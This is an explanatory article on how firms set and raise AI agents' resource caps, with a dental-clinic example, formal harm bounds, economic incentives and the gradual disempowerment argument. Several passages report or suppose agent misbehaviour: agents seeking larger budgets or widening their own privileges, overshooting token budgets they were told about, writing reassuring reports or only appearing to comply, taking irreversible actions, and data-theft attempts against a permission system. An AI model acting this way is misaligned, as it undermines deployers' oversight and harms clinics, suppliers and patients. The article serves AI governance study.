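# When the firm deploying an AI agent can raise the agent's resource caps

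## What a resource cap is and how a deployer raises it

An AI agent is a computer program that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent works in steps. The model reads the task and chooses a tool, such as a web search or an order form. The program around the model runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. This continues until the agent finishes, asks for help or hits a limit. Researchers have no agreed definition of the term. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

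A resource cap is a limit on what an AI agent may spend, which systems it may reach or what it may do without asking. The deployer, or operator, is the firm or person that runs the agent for its own purposes and sets the agent's caps. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. One company can be both, as when Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write Anthropic's own software. The agent's actions also affect people who usually have no say in its caps, such as customers, employees, suppliers and anyone whose medical record is in a database the agent can read.

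Sources use different names for these roles. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies adopting agents, calls the deployer the "adopter" and holds it accountable for the agent's results. The guide uses "developer" for the engineers who build the agent around the model. Those engineers may well be the deployer's own staff.

Caps matter because what an agent can do to the world depends on more than its model. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, points out that the same model can power an assistant that only reads records or an agent with authority to change them. Tests of the model cannot show whether either deployment is justified.

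### Four kinds of cap

The most familiar cap is on money. The payments company Stripe, for example, issues virtual cards for agents. Sample code in the product's manual, *Issuing for agents*, limits a card to $1,000 a month and $100 per purchase. The deployer can also restrict the card to certain kinds of merchant, so that a travel-booking agent can pay airlines and hotels but not restaurants. When the agent tries to pay, Stripe sends the deployer's system a request to approve or decline the charge. By default, the system has two seconds to respond before the card's standing rules apply. The final charge can still exceed the amount the deployer approved. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant collects $92 on an approval for $75, and the deployer has to dispute the difference afterwards.

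Computing power costs money too, but a deployer can cap it separately, in minutes or in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The program around the model keeps count and ends the run at the limit. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites a test of very long programming tasks in which each attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average. Bhati recommends a hard budget for each task and a rule that stops the agent or calls in a person once further attempts bring too little progress to justify their cost.

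Caps on access limit what an agent can read or change. The agent gets its own account, and the database or email system checks that account's permissions on every request. With read-only access, the agent can look up a stock level, but the database blocks any attempt to change it. Because the check happens in the database, it holds even if the model misreads its instructions or is tricked by a malicious email. Cuneo and colleagues recommend this arrangement, where it is feasible, for any prohibition with serious consequences, since filters that inspect an agent's inputs and outputs can miss things. Rules that only match the text of a command are weaker. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, does not stop the same command written slightly differently.

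The remaining cap limits what the agent can do without approval. Many employees work under a similar limit when they can fill in a purchase order but need a manager's signature to send it. In Claude Code, the deployer writes three lists of rules, for actions to deny, actions to ask about and actions to allow. The program checks the lists in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow permission cannot create an exception to a broad ban. The program enforces these rules regardless of what the model decides, so a written instruction to be careful may change what the model attempts but not what the program allows. A setting that lets the agent act without asking a person to confirm each action is called auto-approve.

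An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person must approve or intervene. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's ability and its tools. An agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while an agent with many tools may have to consult its user before using them. A deployer can therefore loosen the approval requirements without changing which tools the agent can use, or the reverse, and the possible harm depends on both.

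### How one purchasing agent's limits rise

Suppose that a firm with four dental clinics uses an agent to order supplies. In January the agent's budget is $1,000 a month, with a limit of $100 per purchase. It can read the stock database but cannot change it. Each run ends after 200,000 tokens. The office manager approves every order.

The World Economic Forum guide sets out how a firm should formally review an agent's limits. Before the agent starts work, the firm writes down what evidence would justify more authority, such as accuracy, time saved or a comparison with human performance. Later the people responsible, including one who answers for the risk, check the evidence and sign. Limits start low, and every increase needs fresh evidence and new signatures. At its review in April, the dental firm goes through three months of orders, finds one duplicate box of gloves, and raises the budget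 to $3,000 a month and $500 per purchase.

Suppose a clinic's sterilizer fails in July and the clinic cannot wait for a replacement, which costs $4,800. The office manager raises the monthly limit to $8,000 and the purchase limit to $5,000 for this one order, and nobody changes them back. The monthly limit renews at its latest value until someone edits it, so the $8,000 limit still applies in December. A deployer who wants the exception to end can instead issue a single-use card, which becomes invalid after the purchase. Claude Code has both lasting and temporary exceptions. A user who answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a request to run a command saves a rule that covers every later session in that project, whereas a similar approval for editing files lapses when the session ends.

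By September the office manager is tired of approving glove orders and writes a rule that orders from existing suppliers need no approval. One existing supplier is an online marketplace that sells nearly everything, so the rule permits far more than the manager intended. Programmers often run into the same problem. In Anthropic's rules for Claude Code, an asterisk stands for any text. A rule that allows "git log" followed by an asterisk lets Claude Code read a project's history in git, the standard tool for keeping versions of code. Without the word "log", the rule allows every git command. A rule that allows anything after "devbox run", which launches other programs, also allows a command that deletes the contents of the current folder.

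In October the company that sells the ordering software changes a default setting. The dental firm does nothing, and its new sessions stop waiting for a person's approval. Claude Code changed in a similar way in 2026. Its sessions used to start in a manual mode, which asks a person before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. From August 14, new sessions on individual and team subscriptions started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons: users approved nearly every request anyway, the second model caught more dangerous commands than people did in the company's tests, and agents could work for longer without interruption. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the manual page on these settings, recent versions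 start in auto mode on every plan, with an exception for organizations that use the company's configuration for US health-privacy law.

Deployers who had already set their own default kept it, and administrators can still switch auto mode off. The same parties can still set the cap, but a firm now has to act to keep step-by-step approval, whereas before it had to act to drop it. If the second model really does catch more than a bored office manager would, the agent may cause less damage than before, though the firm can no longer count on a person having seen each action. Payments may change in the same way. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet for consumers' agents in which a person reviews every request to spend, and announces plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval.

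In November the firm gives the agent the new task of correcting the stock records when deliveries arrive and chasing late suppliers by email. This requires more than read-only access, so the firm grants write access to the database and an email account. The budget is unchanged, yet the agent can now wipe the stock records of four clinics or make a supplier a promise the firm never intended. Cuneo and colleagues would require a new decision for this change. In their fictional example, a bank's assistant pays bills after the client approves each payment. The assistant may not handle a new source of bills until the bank has repeated the relevant security and privacy checks, and it would need separate authorization to manage a client's investments. The World Economic Forum guide calls growth without such a check "silent scope creep" and advises firms to state in advance which changes would take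 an agent outside its intended use.

By December the agent can spend eight times its original budget, edit records it could previously only read, and place most orders without anyone seeing them. Only the April review required anyone to look at how the agent had performed.

### Raising a cap and breaking one

The agent broke no rules during that year. An agent might also gain resources by exploiting a flaw in the payment software, using a password it finds in a file, or obtaining money or computing power from strangers outside the firm. In those cases the agent escapes limits that the deployer still wants to enforce, and the remedies are security and monitoring.

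Some products already prevent an agent from raising its own cap. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports on one such product, a card that Mercury, a financial technology company, launched for agents in August 2026. A person has to create the card, and Mercury's system declines any purchase outside the firm's rules. Cuneo and colleagues likewise hold that no level of independence entitles an agent to expand its own privileges. Neither the card nor this principle restrains the dental firm, which may change the cap whenever it likes. Stripe tells deployers that they can loosen an agent's spending controls when they approve a bigger budget, or remove the controls "for trusted agents with broad mandates".

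It can be unclear whether the deployer or the agent raised a cap. Stripe suggests that an agent track its own spending and request a larger budget before the money runs out. If a manager agrees, the manager has raised the cap, even though the agent proposed it. A deployer can also let an agent create new cards, which Stripe's software supports on some accounts. If the agent then creates a card for itself within that permission, it has broken no rule. The deployer raised the cap when it granted the permission, quite possibly without seeing this as a decision about money.

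### Whether such a cap can bound an agent's impact

An impact bound is a guarantee that the harm an agent can cause stays below a stated level. In January the dental firm could have promised that its agent would not waste more than $1,000 in a month, allowing for a disputed charge. But that promise depended on a limit the firm itself could change, and it takes some mathematics to work out how much of a formal bound remains when the limit can change. The firm had reasons to raise the limit, because higher limits saved the office manager's time and got supplies to the clinics sooner. Competition from a rival chain with a less restricted agent would have added to the pressure. Part of any harm would have fallen on suppliers and patients.

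Views differ on whether a cap limits an agent's impact over time when the deployer sets the cap and gains by raising it. One view is that it does not, because the deployer could raise it at any time. Another is that it does, provided that each increase follows evidence that the agent can be trusted with more. A third is that a cap limits impact only if someone other than the deployer controls it, such as a regulator, an insurer or an outside body of the kind that would issue the "autonomy certificates" that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes.

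## What a cap guarantees once it can be raised

A cap is an appealing safety measure because a firm can rely on it without knowing the agent's goals. Let c be the cap for one period, such as a month, and let f(c) be the greatest harm an agent could do in that period with everything c allows. The harm in that period cannot exceed f(c), whether the agent is careful, incompetent or manipulated by a malicious email. For an agent that can only waste money, f(c) is the budget.

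The same reasoning applies to permissions. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that an agent with no way to send anything out cannot leak confidential documents, whatever text it reads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists limits on autonomy among the techniques for making AI safer in critical roles, and notes that some early agents took irreversible harmful actions their users had not anticipated.

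### What the bound assumes

The cap has to cover everything the agent could use to do harm, so in practice c is a list of limits. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a formal framework with separate limits on tokens, calls to outside services, web searches, computing time and money. Reaching any one of them ends the run. A gap in the list can make the other limits useless. For example, a $1,000 budget is little protection against an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that such an agent can allocate resources to itself or widen its own privileges.

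Muruaga tested the *Bounded Agents* system, which forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing someone outside the firm. With a complete list of forbidden pairs, the system blocked all 544 attempts at data theft in a standard set of test cases. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded.

A low cap also helps only if f(c) is small when c is small. An agent with a bigger budget can do everything it could do with a smaller one, so f(c) never falls as c rises, but it may be high even at a low cap. An agent with $10 and permission to delete patient records can do more damage than one with $10,000 and access to a glove catalogue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes more generally that a minor fault can have worse consequences than a major one if essential services depend on the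 part that fails. It adds that extra resources need not increase harm, since an agent may use them for checking and recovery. A firm therefore has to estimate f for each permission, and any errors in those estimates carry over to the bound.

Finally, something has to enforce the cap. Ye and Tan explain that this is hard for tokens because the program running the model gets a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but cannot stop the current one at the limit. In one of their tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it. If the deployer also limits each call to m tokens, and the agent makes one call at a time, the overshoot is at most m and the true bound is f(c + m). Telling the model its budget and relying on it to comply is weaker still, and Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded a tight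 budget they had been told about.

### When the cap changes

Suppose the deployer sets the cap to c₁ in the first period, c₂ in the second, and so on up to cₙ in the last. The harm in any one period is at most f of the highest cap reached, and the total harm is at most f(c₁) + f(c₂) + … + f(cₙ). If the cap stays at c, the total is at most n × f(c), which still grows with time, but at a rate the firm knows in advance.

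Nobody can calculate the general version until the caps are known, and in January the dental firm knew only the first one. A fixed ceiling, a level above which the deployer cannot raise the cap, would solve this. With a ceiling C, the firm can promise from the start that no month's harm will exceed f(C). Without one, for any amount of harm the firm names, some permitted series of increases would allow more, unless the harm an agent could do is limited even with no cap. In that case the guarantee comes from the agent's circumstances, and the cap adds nothing to it.

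Repeated moderate increases can produce a very large budget. Suppose the dental firm had started at $1,000 a month and raised the budget by 50% every quarter.

| Quarters since the start | Monthly cap | Total the agent could have spent | Total under a constant $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $5,063 | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| 8 | $25,629 | $148,000 | $24,000 |
| 12 | about $130,000 | $772,000 | $36,000 |
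| 20 | about $3.3 million | $19.9 million | $60,000 |

If a firm raises a $1,000 monthly cap by 50% twenty times, the first increase adds $500 a month and the twentieth adds about $1.1 million. But a manager who compares each new cap only with the last one sees the same 50% increase every time.

Real firms may well stop sooner. If the dental firm had added $500, then $250, then $125, and kept halving the increase, the cap would never have reached $2,000. But only the firm's restraint would have kept it below that amount, and the firm could abandon that restraint at any review. A firm that is sure it will follow such a pattern could accept a fixed ceiling of $2,000 without losing anything.

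Adding up the caps across periods also assumes that each period starts afresh. Muruaga's system checks for forbidden combinations of actions only within a single session, so an agent that reads a file in one session and emails it in the next gets past the check, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Similarly, an agent that can carry over its unspent budget, or keep using an account it opened in March, begins April with more than April's cap allows.

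### When the agent's conduct moves the cap

Deployers often raise a cap because the agent has done well. The current month's cap still holds whatever the agent's goals, but future caps depend on the agent's behavior, and therefore on whatever produces that behavior. A clumsy agent might keep a $1,000 cap for years while a capable one's cap rises to $3.3 million, so the agents with the best records could do the most harm.

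*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. In one example, a system recommends posts and aims for clicks. Its choice of posts affects the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system can get more clicks by changing what the user thinks. The paper calls this an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. The same analysis applies to a purchasing agent whose cap the firm can raise. The agent's conduct affects its budget, and its budget affects how well it can keep the clinics stocked, so it has an instrumental control incentive over its own cap. If the firm fixes the cap in advance, there is no arrow from conduct to budget, and the agent no longer has this incentive.

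Researchers disagree about whether a real agent would act on such an incentive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that resources are useful for almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) stated the idea mathematically and found "at least an element of truth" in it, but also showed that it often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals one cannot always tell which option gives it more power. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power, which a program that buys gloves does not have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more skeptical. It argues that it is much harder to show that an agent will pursue power than to show that power would help it reach its goals, since agents have several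 goals and may not sacrifice the rest for one.

That objection is stronger against predictions that AI will disempower humanity, where the agent would have to accept terrible consequences to gain power. Here, an agent that wants a bigger budget gives up very little, because it can get one by doing the job well. The deployer sees the same good work whether the agent cares about the clinics or the budget. (How much a good record can reveal about the difference is a separate problem.) And a guarantee that is supposed to hold whatever the agent wants has to hold for an agent that wants resources, even if such agents are rare.

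Some agents can also end up with higher caps even if no agent wants them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how developers and users may create a selection pressure by discarding and replacing agents according to their performance after release. Suppose a firm starts two agents on $1,000 a month. Managers prefer one agent's results and raise its budget by 50% a quarter, and the other's by 10%. After 12 quarters their monthly budgets are about $130,000 and $3,100, so the favored agent controls 98% of the money. It may be better at buying supplies, or it may only write more reassuring reports. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which is mainly about how training shapes a model, sums up the principle as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". For instance, if praise from developers tends to come with more influence, a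 tendency to seek praise will gain influence.

Selection can work in the deployer's favor. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which some AI systems spend resources on helping people while others spend everything on copying themselves. Systems that share the same technology can all fail at once, and people then choose which ones to restore. If people identify the helpful systems accurately enough, and the systems cannot easily recover without human help, selection favors helpfulness even though it leaves fewer resources for copying. Below a certain level of accuracy, selection favors no helpfulness at all. When people evaluate badly and punish harshly, selection can favor systems that only appear to comply. By analogy, whether a deployer that raises caps on performance ends up with agents that are better or only look better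 may depend on how well it can judge them.

The firm's judgment may get worse as it raises the caps. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines companies that check an AI's work carefully at first, stop checking after months or years without a correction, and later give the AI access to bank accounts. Hendrycks presents the story as speculative, and it predates most of today's agents.

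### What the formal frameworks prove

Several research groups have tried to give limits on agents a mathematical basis, mostly for cases where one agent delegates work to others. In Ye and Tan's framework, the budgets an agent hands out cannot add up to more than its own. They tested this rule on 50 research tasks, each with three agents working in sequence. The allocations never broke the rule, although one agent overshot its share in the incident described above. In another experiment, agents attempted 70 programming problems with and without a contract. The contract limited them to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while agents without it had six rounds and no token limit. Average token use was 90% lower with the contract. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with it and 60.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

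Ferreira (2026), in the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, applies a similar rule to authority in general: "Authority can shrink along a delegation chain, but it cannot grow." Ferreira presents this as a requirement for a well-governed system and does not prove that any particular system meets it. Muruaga proves a version for chains in which each agent receives only the permissions that appear in both its delegator's set and its own role's set, and inherits the record of what the chain has already used. The overlap of two sets is never larger than either set, so the damage an agent can do stays the same or shrinks at each step. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves a similar result for the reusable skills that agents call on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), however, describes the idea as an intuition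 shared by a small number of early sources and warns against reading it as a settled consensus.

These rules stop an agent from getting around its limits by giving work to a helper with wider ones. But they only constrain agents relative to others in the same chain, and the deployer sets the first agent's limits. If the deployer doubles that agent's budget, every agent below it can receive twice as much without breaking a rule. Ye and Tan take the top budget as given. In Muruaga's system, limits can only tighten during a session, but the deployer chooses the starting limits for the next one. Ferreira forbids an agent to change its hard limits through its own learning, but allows the principal, the person or organization the agent acts for, to amend them by explicit approval. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a new grant from an independent authority when an agent needs more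 than its delegator can give. If that authority is another manager at the same firm, the firm can still raise its own limit.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample argument for a system that could cause serious harm but whose restrictions prevent it. One stated premise is that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous capabilities. When the restriction is a cap that the deployer can raise, that premise is a prediction about what the deployer will do, and no test of the agent can confirm it.

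### Time to notice and reverse

Defenders of adjustable caps can reply that limiting the harm in each period is valuable even if the total has no limit. If this month's harm cannot exceed f(c), the deployer has a chance to see what went wrong and lower the cap before next month. Ye and Tan open with a case from late 2025 that had no such limit, in which two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days, and the team learned of it from a bill for $47,000, or about $4,300 a day. A cap of $1,000 a day would have held the loss to roughly $11,000 even if nobody had noticed the loop, and an agent that keeps hitting its daily limit is easier to notice.

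If a deployer needs d periods to discover a problem and lower the cap, the harm in the meantime is at most d × f(c), as long as nobody raises the cap while the problem is hidden. This bound is reassuring only if the harm is discovered reasonably soon. A duplicate order turns up in the stockroom within days, but a slow drift toward overpriced suppliers might go unnoticed through several quarterly reviews, each of which raises the cap.

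The harm also has to be reversible, or at least bearable. The dental firm can return a box of gloves but cannot recall a patient file that its agent has emailed to a stranger. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in before it is complete. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the warning in a discussion of AI that could change the whole planet, and treats a system that becomes unstoppable after its release the same as one that was unstoppable from the start. At a single firm, too, mistakes that are easy to undo at $1,000 a month may be impossible to undo at $3.3 million, so an assessment made at the first cap does not carry over to the twentieth.

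Lowering a cap can also be slow. *The Agent Operating System* notes that an agent working out of contact may not learn immediately that its authority has ended. The paper recommends that permissions for risky actions expire quickly unless someone renews them.

Dependence on the agent is harder to overcome. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organization can have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. After three years of rising budgets, perhaps nobody at the dental firm remembers how to order supplies, and a return to $1,000 a month would leave four clinics without gloves. The firm can limit this disruption if some of its staff still know the job and occasionally do it without the agent.

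## Why a deployer that profits would raise the cap

Without a fixed ceiling, a deployer can set its agent's cap as high as it likes. The dental firm in the earlier example raised its agent's monthly budget eightfold in a year, mostly without thinking about it. A firm that thought carefully and cared only about profit might have raised it further.

### Harm that falls on other people

A higher cap lets an agent do more business, so the firm's profit rises with the cap c. Expected harm usually rises too. Expected harm is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, so it is normally well below f(c), the worst the agent could do. The harm share, s, is the fraction of the harm from the agent's failures that the deployer itself pays for, through spoiled stock, refunds or damages. A firm that cares only about its own money picks the cap that maximizes:

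profit − s × expected harm

Suppose, for example, that a cap of c produces a yearly profit of 20√c and expected harm of c, all in thousands of dollars. Each increase in the cap earns less than the one before, as the agent runs out of good opportunities. Raising the cap by another $1,000 adds about 10/√c thousand dollars of profit and costs the firm s thousand dollars in harm. The firm stops raising the cap when the two are equal, at c = 100/s².

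| Harm share | Chosen cap | Profit | Expected harm | Firm's net gain | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 | 400 | −800 |

A firm chooses a cap of $100,000 if it pays for all the harm, and $1.6 million if it pays for a quarter. In the second case, it ends up $400,000 ahead, and other people bear $1.2 million of expected harm.

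The sixteenfold difference comes partly from the formula. If expected harm were c²/100, which grows faster as the cap rises, the two firms would choose caps of about $63,000 and $159,000. When harm climbs this steeply, a firm that bears only a quarter of it has less room to raise the cap, because even that quarter soon becomes expensive.

A rising cap also doesn't prove that a firm is ignoring the harm. Suppose a better model doubles the profit to 40√c while expected harm stays at c. The firm that pays for all the harm raises its cap from $100,000 to $400,000. With the better model, the total gain to everyone is $400,000 at the new cap, compared with $300,000 at the old one. An outsider who saw only the two caps could not tell this firm from one that had found a way to make other people pay for the harm.

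Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between private and public interest to widen. In their model, the cost of having agents do a task falls quickly, while the cost of checking the result depends on people's time and falls much less. As a result, more and more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that deploys agents on such work keeps the gains, while the hidden risk builds up outside the firm. The paper is a theory of the whole economy and does not estimate the size of the effect at any actual firm.

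One cap can cover several kinds of harm, and the firm may bear a very different share of each. If the dental firm's agent orders the wrong gloves, the firm pays nearly the whole cost of the mistake. If the agent leaks patient records, the patients suffer most of the harm, and the firm pays only what they can recover from it. A profit-seeking owner would therefore watch the glove budget more closely than the agent's access to records, even though a leak is the greater danger.

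#### Liability and firms that cannot pay

The law can raise the harm share by making the deployer compensate victims. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper that cites the case, adds that deployers have less and less excuse for surprise. Public reports now describe agents that exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, so a deployer knows or ought to know that this can happen.

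Liability can also fall on someone other than the deployer. The same paper cites *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US federal court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. If the vendor pays part of the damages, victims may be better off while the deployer's share falls.

Even a strict rule leaves the share s below 1 if many victims never claim. To claim, they have to notice the harm, trace it to the agent and think a lawsuit worth the trouble. If only one victim in four is compensated, and the harms are similar, s is about a quarter. Courts could make up the difference by awarding successful claimants four times the damage they suffered.

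Legal damages deter a firm only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a firm with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million disaster. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the firm can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $20,000, a harm share of 4%. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $250,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $10,000. The firm will not buy it, even if the legal damages are doubled.

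Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the effect. However, a firm that expects to go bankrupt after an accident may spend freely on precautions, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. Trout notes that this incentive weakens as accidents become rarer, so it does little to prevent improbable disasters. A deployer may also escape payment because the person behind the agent is dead, hard to find or beyond the court's jurisdiction (*How to Count AIs*, 2026).

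Compulsory insurance is one remedy. A judgment-proof firm would not buy cover voluntarily, since it has little to lose, but if it must, it pays a yearly premium for harm it could never pay for itself. The effect on the cap depends on how the insurer sets that premium. In the example above, a premium that rises by $1,000 for each additional $1,000 of expected harm makes the firm behave as if s were 1 and choose a cap of $100,000. If the premium is flat, raising the cap further costs the firm nothing once it has paid, so it has no reason to stop. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this danger, which economists call moral hazard, and argues that liability should depend on whether someone verified the agent's constraints.

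A deployer could instead post a bond. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models a deployer that forfeits part of its bond when an authorized agent causes verified harm. The deployer can lose no more than the bond while the agent stays within its authorized limits, but it faces unlimited liability if the agent operates outside them. This gives the firm a reason not to quietly raise a cap above the level it declared. It still forfeits none of the bond for harm that nobody verifies.

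### Budgets the firm cannot hold itself to

Even a firm that pays for everything itself may raise a cap beyond what it would have approved at the start. Suppose a firm gives an agent $10,000 to convert an old customer database, a job worth $15,000 to the firm. The agent spends the $10,000 without finishing, and an engineer estimates that another $8,000 will complete the work. The firm would not have approved $18,000 at the start, because it would lose $3,000. But the $10,000 is now gone either way, and the firm will be $10,000 down if it stops but only $3,000 down if it pays the other $8,000 and gets the finished job. So the manager raises the cap, which is the right decision on these figures.

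But if the engineer's estimate is wrong, the same reasoning justifies another extension. After three extensions of $8,000 each, the firm has spent $34,000 on a job worth $15,000, even though each extension looked profitable when the firm approved it. A manager who learns from the overruns will stop sooner. If there is only an even chance that another $8,000 will finish the job, and an unfinished database is worth nothing, the extension brings in $7,500 on average, which is less than it costs.

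The economist János Kornai studied this problem in the centrally planned economies of Eastern Europe, where governments kept rescuing state-owned firms that overspent, and he called it the soft budget constraint. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, defines it as a situation in which a bank or government cannot keep an enterprise to a fixed budget.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin built a model in which this happens even when the lender cares only about profit. Fast projects need one loan and make money. Slow projects need two loans and lose money overall. The bank cannot tell them apart until it has made the first loan. By then, the bank loses less by finishing a slow project than by abandoning it, just as with the database, so it lends again. Borrowers know this in advance, so people with slow projects apply for loans they would not have sought from a bank that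 could refuse the second one. The bank then funds projects it would have turned down if it had known they were slow.

In a firm that runs agents, whoever proposes work for them is in the borrower's position. A department head who knows that the firm always finishes what an agent has started has little reason to estimate honestly the resources a job will need, because a low estimate gets the job approved and the firm raises the cap later.

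#### When a budget stays hard

In the model, dividing the money between two banks, each with enough for only one loan, can prevent the second loan. A slow project then has to get its second loan from the other bank, which will want a share of the proceeds. The first bank now earns less from supervising the project, so it supervises less, the project becomes less likely to succeed, and the second loan may no longer be worth making. Borrowers with slow projects expect to be refused the second loan, so they do not apply for the first.

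Such a split is hard to reproduce inside one firm. Maskin and Xu argue in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (2001) that renegotiation is easier under a single administration than between separate parties in a market. A manager can raise an agent's cap by emailing the finance department. If an outside client has paid a fixed price for the job, getting more money requires a new negotiation, and the client may refuse.

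In a model by David Li that Maskin describes, budgets become softer because either the lender or the borrower can insist on more funding. A firm has the same problem if the team that uses the agent can raise the agent's cap without the finance department's consent.

Maskin also describes a model by Ilya Segal in which a monopolist turns down an investment that would have made it profitable, because the government will pay even more to keep it running. Clinic staff who have forgotten how to order supplies by hand put their head office in a position similar to the government's, even if they didn't mean to.

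A reputation for toughness might also keep budgets hard. A firm that runs hundreds of agents could abandon a few half-finished jobs, at a loss, so that department heads give better estimates later. Maskin observes that such a reputation fails in the models only by assumption, with no explanation of why.

The evidence behind these theories comes from banks and state-owned industry. AI agents' budgets are usually smaller and a firm can review them more often, so overruns may be easier to catch. Raising a cap can also save money. A firm with a $10,000 limit it could not raise would have thrown away the half-converted database and been $7,000 worse off than if it had finished the conversion.

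### When a competitor raises its cap

Suppose two rival firms each decide whether to hold their agents' caps or raise them. The table gives the first firm's profit in an invented example, and the second firm faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds | Rival raises |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds | 10 | 5 |
| Firm raises | 13 | 8 |

If the rival holds, the firm earns 13 by raising and 10 by holding. If the rival raises, the firm earns 8 by raising and 5 by holding. The firm earns more by raising either way, and so does the rival. Both therefore raise and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the risks.

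If a firm that raises its cap bears 4 more in expected harm, raising earns it 9 when the rival holds and 4 when the rival raises, so holding is better in both cases. Any addition above 3 would have the same effect. If a higher cap causes 16 of additional harm, a law that increases the firm's share of that harm from zero to a quarter is enough to stop the race, even though others would still bear the rest.

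The firms might also restrain themselves if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm leaves its cap alone until the other raises, then raises its own every year after that. A firm that raises first earns 13 that year and 8 a year afterwards, compared with 10 a year if both hold. Holding is worth at least as much as raising if the firm values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. But each firm would need to know whether the other had raised its cap, and the limits on an agent are usually internal settings that a rival cannot see.

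More rivals can make the problem worse. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales at every firm in the sector. With N identical firms, each keeps all of its own savings but bears only 1/N of the lost sales that its layoffs cause. Suppose automating one job saves a firm $30,000 and costs the whole sector $50,000 in sales. A monopolist would keep the worker. With two firms, each would automate, because it would save $30,000 and lose only $25,000 of its own sales. With ten firms, a firm that automated one job would lose only $5,000 of its own sales.

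In their model, each firm automates more than the firms would jointly choose, even though all of them can see the consequences. A voluntary agreement does not hold, because each firm gains by breaking it whatever the others do. The harm they model is lost consumer demand, not accidents caused by agents. Their firms also choose only once, so the truce described above cannot form. The same reasoning applies to accidents if the damage spreads across an industry. For instance, a disaster caused by one clinic's agent might make patients distrust every clinic that uses an agent.

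### From two firms to a whole economy

The gradual disempowerment argument, which appeared in January 2025, applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes it to Jan Kulveit and colleagues and summarizes it before criticizing it. In that summary, AI replaces people's labor and then their part in economic decisions. AI-generated material changes the culture, and governments come to rely on AI administration that works well but leaves citizens little say. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process becomes effectively irreversible. The argument does not assume a sudden leap in AI's abilities or an AI that sets out to seize power.

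*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition between firms could produce this result. Managers who refuse to rely on AI fall behind those who rely on it. The systems first write emails and handle office tasks, then supervise departments and run supply chains too complex for anyone to follow. Once these systems set the pace of competition, firms need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills to take the work back. Control passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

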